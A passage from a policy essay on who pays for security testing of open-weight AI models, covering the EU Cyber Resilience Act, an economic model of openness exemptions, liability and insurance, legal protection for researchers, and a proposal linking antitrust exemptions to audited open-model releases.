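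The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, and most of its duties begin in December 2027. A company that sells a product must check the components it took from others, including free ones. If it finds a flaw in one, it must tell whoever maintains the component and share any fix it writes. This is a form of compulsory contribution, since the company must share findings and fixes that it paid for.

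Volunteers who write free software outside any business have no such duties. The Act has a separate category, the open-source software steward, for organisations such as foundations that support free software intended for commercial use. Stewards need a cybersecurity policy, must cooperate with regulators and must report certain problems, but they can't be fined for breaking these rules. Companies that sell products and their customers therefore pay most of the cost.

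The Act also allows voluntary programmes to certify the security of free software, and software makers, users and public authorities could all help finance them. A similar programme for model files would come close to providing the shared testing that adopters lack. The existing rules may not cover one, because the Act defines free software by its source code, and weights aren't source code in the usual sense. Many adopters, such as a bank that downloads a model for its own staff, would also fall outside the Act because they aren't selling a product.

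### What an exemption encourages

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how exemptions like the AI Act's affect developers. In the model, a developer chooses how open to make its AI system, from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open), and another company then adapts the system for a particular market. A regulator sets a threshold, θ, above which the system counts as open. A developer whose system falls below the threshold pays a regulatory cost, p.

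The developer opens its system up to the threshold only if p is at least

θ × (δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c) × α₁

Here α₀ and α₁ are the system's performance before and after the other company adapts it, δ is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed system, ε is the benefit to its reputation from being open, and c is the cost of running the system. Revenue equals α₁. Suppose α₀ and α₁ are both 1, δ is 0.5, ε is 0.15, c is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5. The developer then opens its system only if staying closed would cost it at least 67 per cent of the revenue. If the cost is lower, the developer stays closed and pays it.

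Qiu and colleagues find that a well-chosen rule can leave both the developer and the company adapting the system better off when performance is low. When performance is high, a rule can at most move money from the developer to the other company. If the threshold is too demanding relative to the penalty, the developer pays the penalty and keeps the system closed, so the rule achieves nothing. If the threshold and penalty are both too high, the developer withdraws from the market. Their model leaves out safety risks and competition between developers.

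This kind of exemption rewards developers for openness, whether or not they have tested anything. A government could make published security tests a condition of the exemption, but this would have much the same effect as raising the threshold. A developer that gains $100,000 from being exempt would not pay $116,800 for a test, and might stop publishing weights.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay when its insecure model harms others. In the earlier example, customers gained as much from the research as the 100 firms did, so the best amount to spend was $40 million. If the firms had to compensate customers in full, each firm's gain from the research would double, but voluntary spending would rise only from $1,000 to $4,000. Liability gives a bank a good reason to test its own system, but it doesn't stop banks from waiting for one another to fund shared research.

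An insurer has more to gain because it covers many adopters. If it insured 100 of the 200 firms in the scanner example and would otherwise have to pay for the losses the scanner prevents, it would save $2 million. It could pay the whole $1 million cost and still be $1 million better off, even if rival insurers used the scanner for free. But it would first have to believe the estimate, and insurers have few known attacks to base one on. It might also keep its findings secret and use them to set more accurate premiums.

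Banks and other adopters would pass part of their premiums on to customers. A careful start-up or hospital might pay too much if the insurer couldn't distinguish it from a careless one, although a standard test would help.

Making the developer liable could discourage free releases. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, partly avoid this by exempting free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A company that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects. A patient harmed by a faulty product could claim compensation, but a bank customer who lost only money generally couldn't. The rules therefore create little pressure to prevent the kind of theft a backdoored login routine would allow.

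### Protecting researchers from lawsuits

Governments can also make research cheaper without paying for it. A researcher who expects a lawsuit may need a lawyer before starting, or may avoid the project. If legal advice cost $10,000, it would use up 17 per cent of a $58,100 grant like the one for the Waterloo students.

Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy binds federal prosecutors, but companies can still sue. Belgium goes further by letting researchers look for flaws in an organisation's systems without permission if they meet certain conditions, such as reporting what they find. They also need the national cybersecurity centre's agreement before publishing, so adopters may not hear about a flaw even if the researcher is protected from prosecution.

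Hacking laws matter less for open weights than for closed models, because a researcher who runs a downloaded model on their own computer isn't breaking into anyone else's. Licence terms could still be a problem, though not under the MIT License that covers GLM 5.2. A researcher who accuses a developer of planting a backdoor might also be sued for defamation. Useful protection would cover breaches of licence terms and honest mistakes in published findings, provided the researcher gave the developer a chance to respond and didn't harm users.

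Legal protection for researchers would cost taxpayers almost nothing, and small adopters would benefit as much as large ones. Developers would lose some power to sue and might have to answer more bad reports. But the protection wouldn't fund salaries, so it would help most with work that researchers already want to do and least with repeated scans of old models.

### Paying in models

A developer can contribute open models instead of money. *Position* proposes requiring leading AI companies to release small open models, and presents this as a way to improve safety without the usual harm to innovation. But somebody would still have to pay the researchers who studied those models.

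Leading American AI companies want Congress to exempt them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including attempts to copy their models by training on the models' outputs. In the Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* (2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose granting the exemption only to companies that agree to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

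The companies would give up some sales of closed models, and adopters would get American weights for free. The Manhattan Institute expects competition between hosts to push the price of using the open models towards the cost of computing. However, customers could pay more if the companies used their meetings to limit competition, so Congress would have to define narrowly what the companies could discuss.

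The proposal is mainly about competing with China, and how much it would improve adopters' security depends on what the evaluation covers. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to publish would look first at what criminals could do with it. A bank would also want a backdoor scan, a test for insecure code and a published report that identified the exact file tested. Congress could require all three, but the tests would cover only the participating companies' models. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute.

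The terms would also have to deal with failed evaluations. The models must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and not so advanced that they give away the company's trade secrets. The Manhattan Institute admits this range may be narrow. If a company kept its antitrust protection after a model failed, it could submit a model it expected to fail and release nothing. If it lost the protection at once, it would have a strong reason to press the evaluator for a pass. Congress could reduce both problems by having someone other than the company choose and pay the evaluator, and by giving the company a fixed time to submit a safer model.
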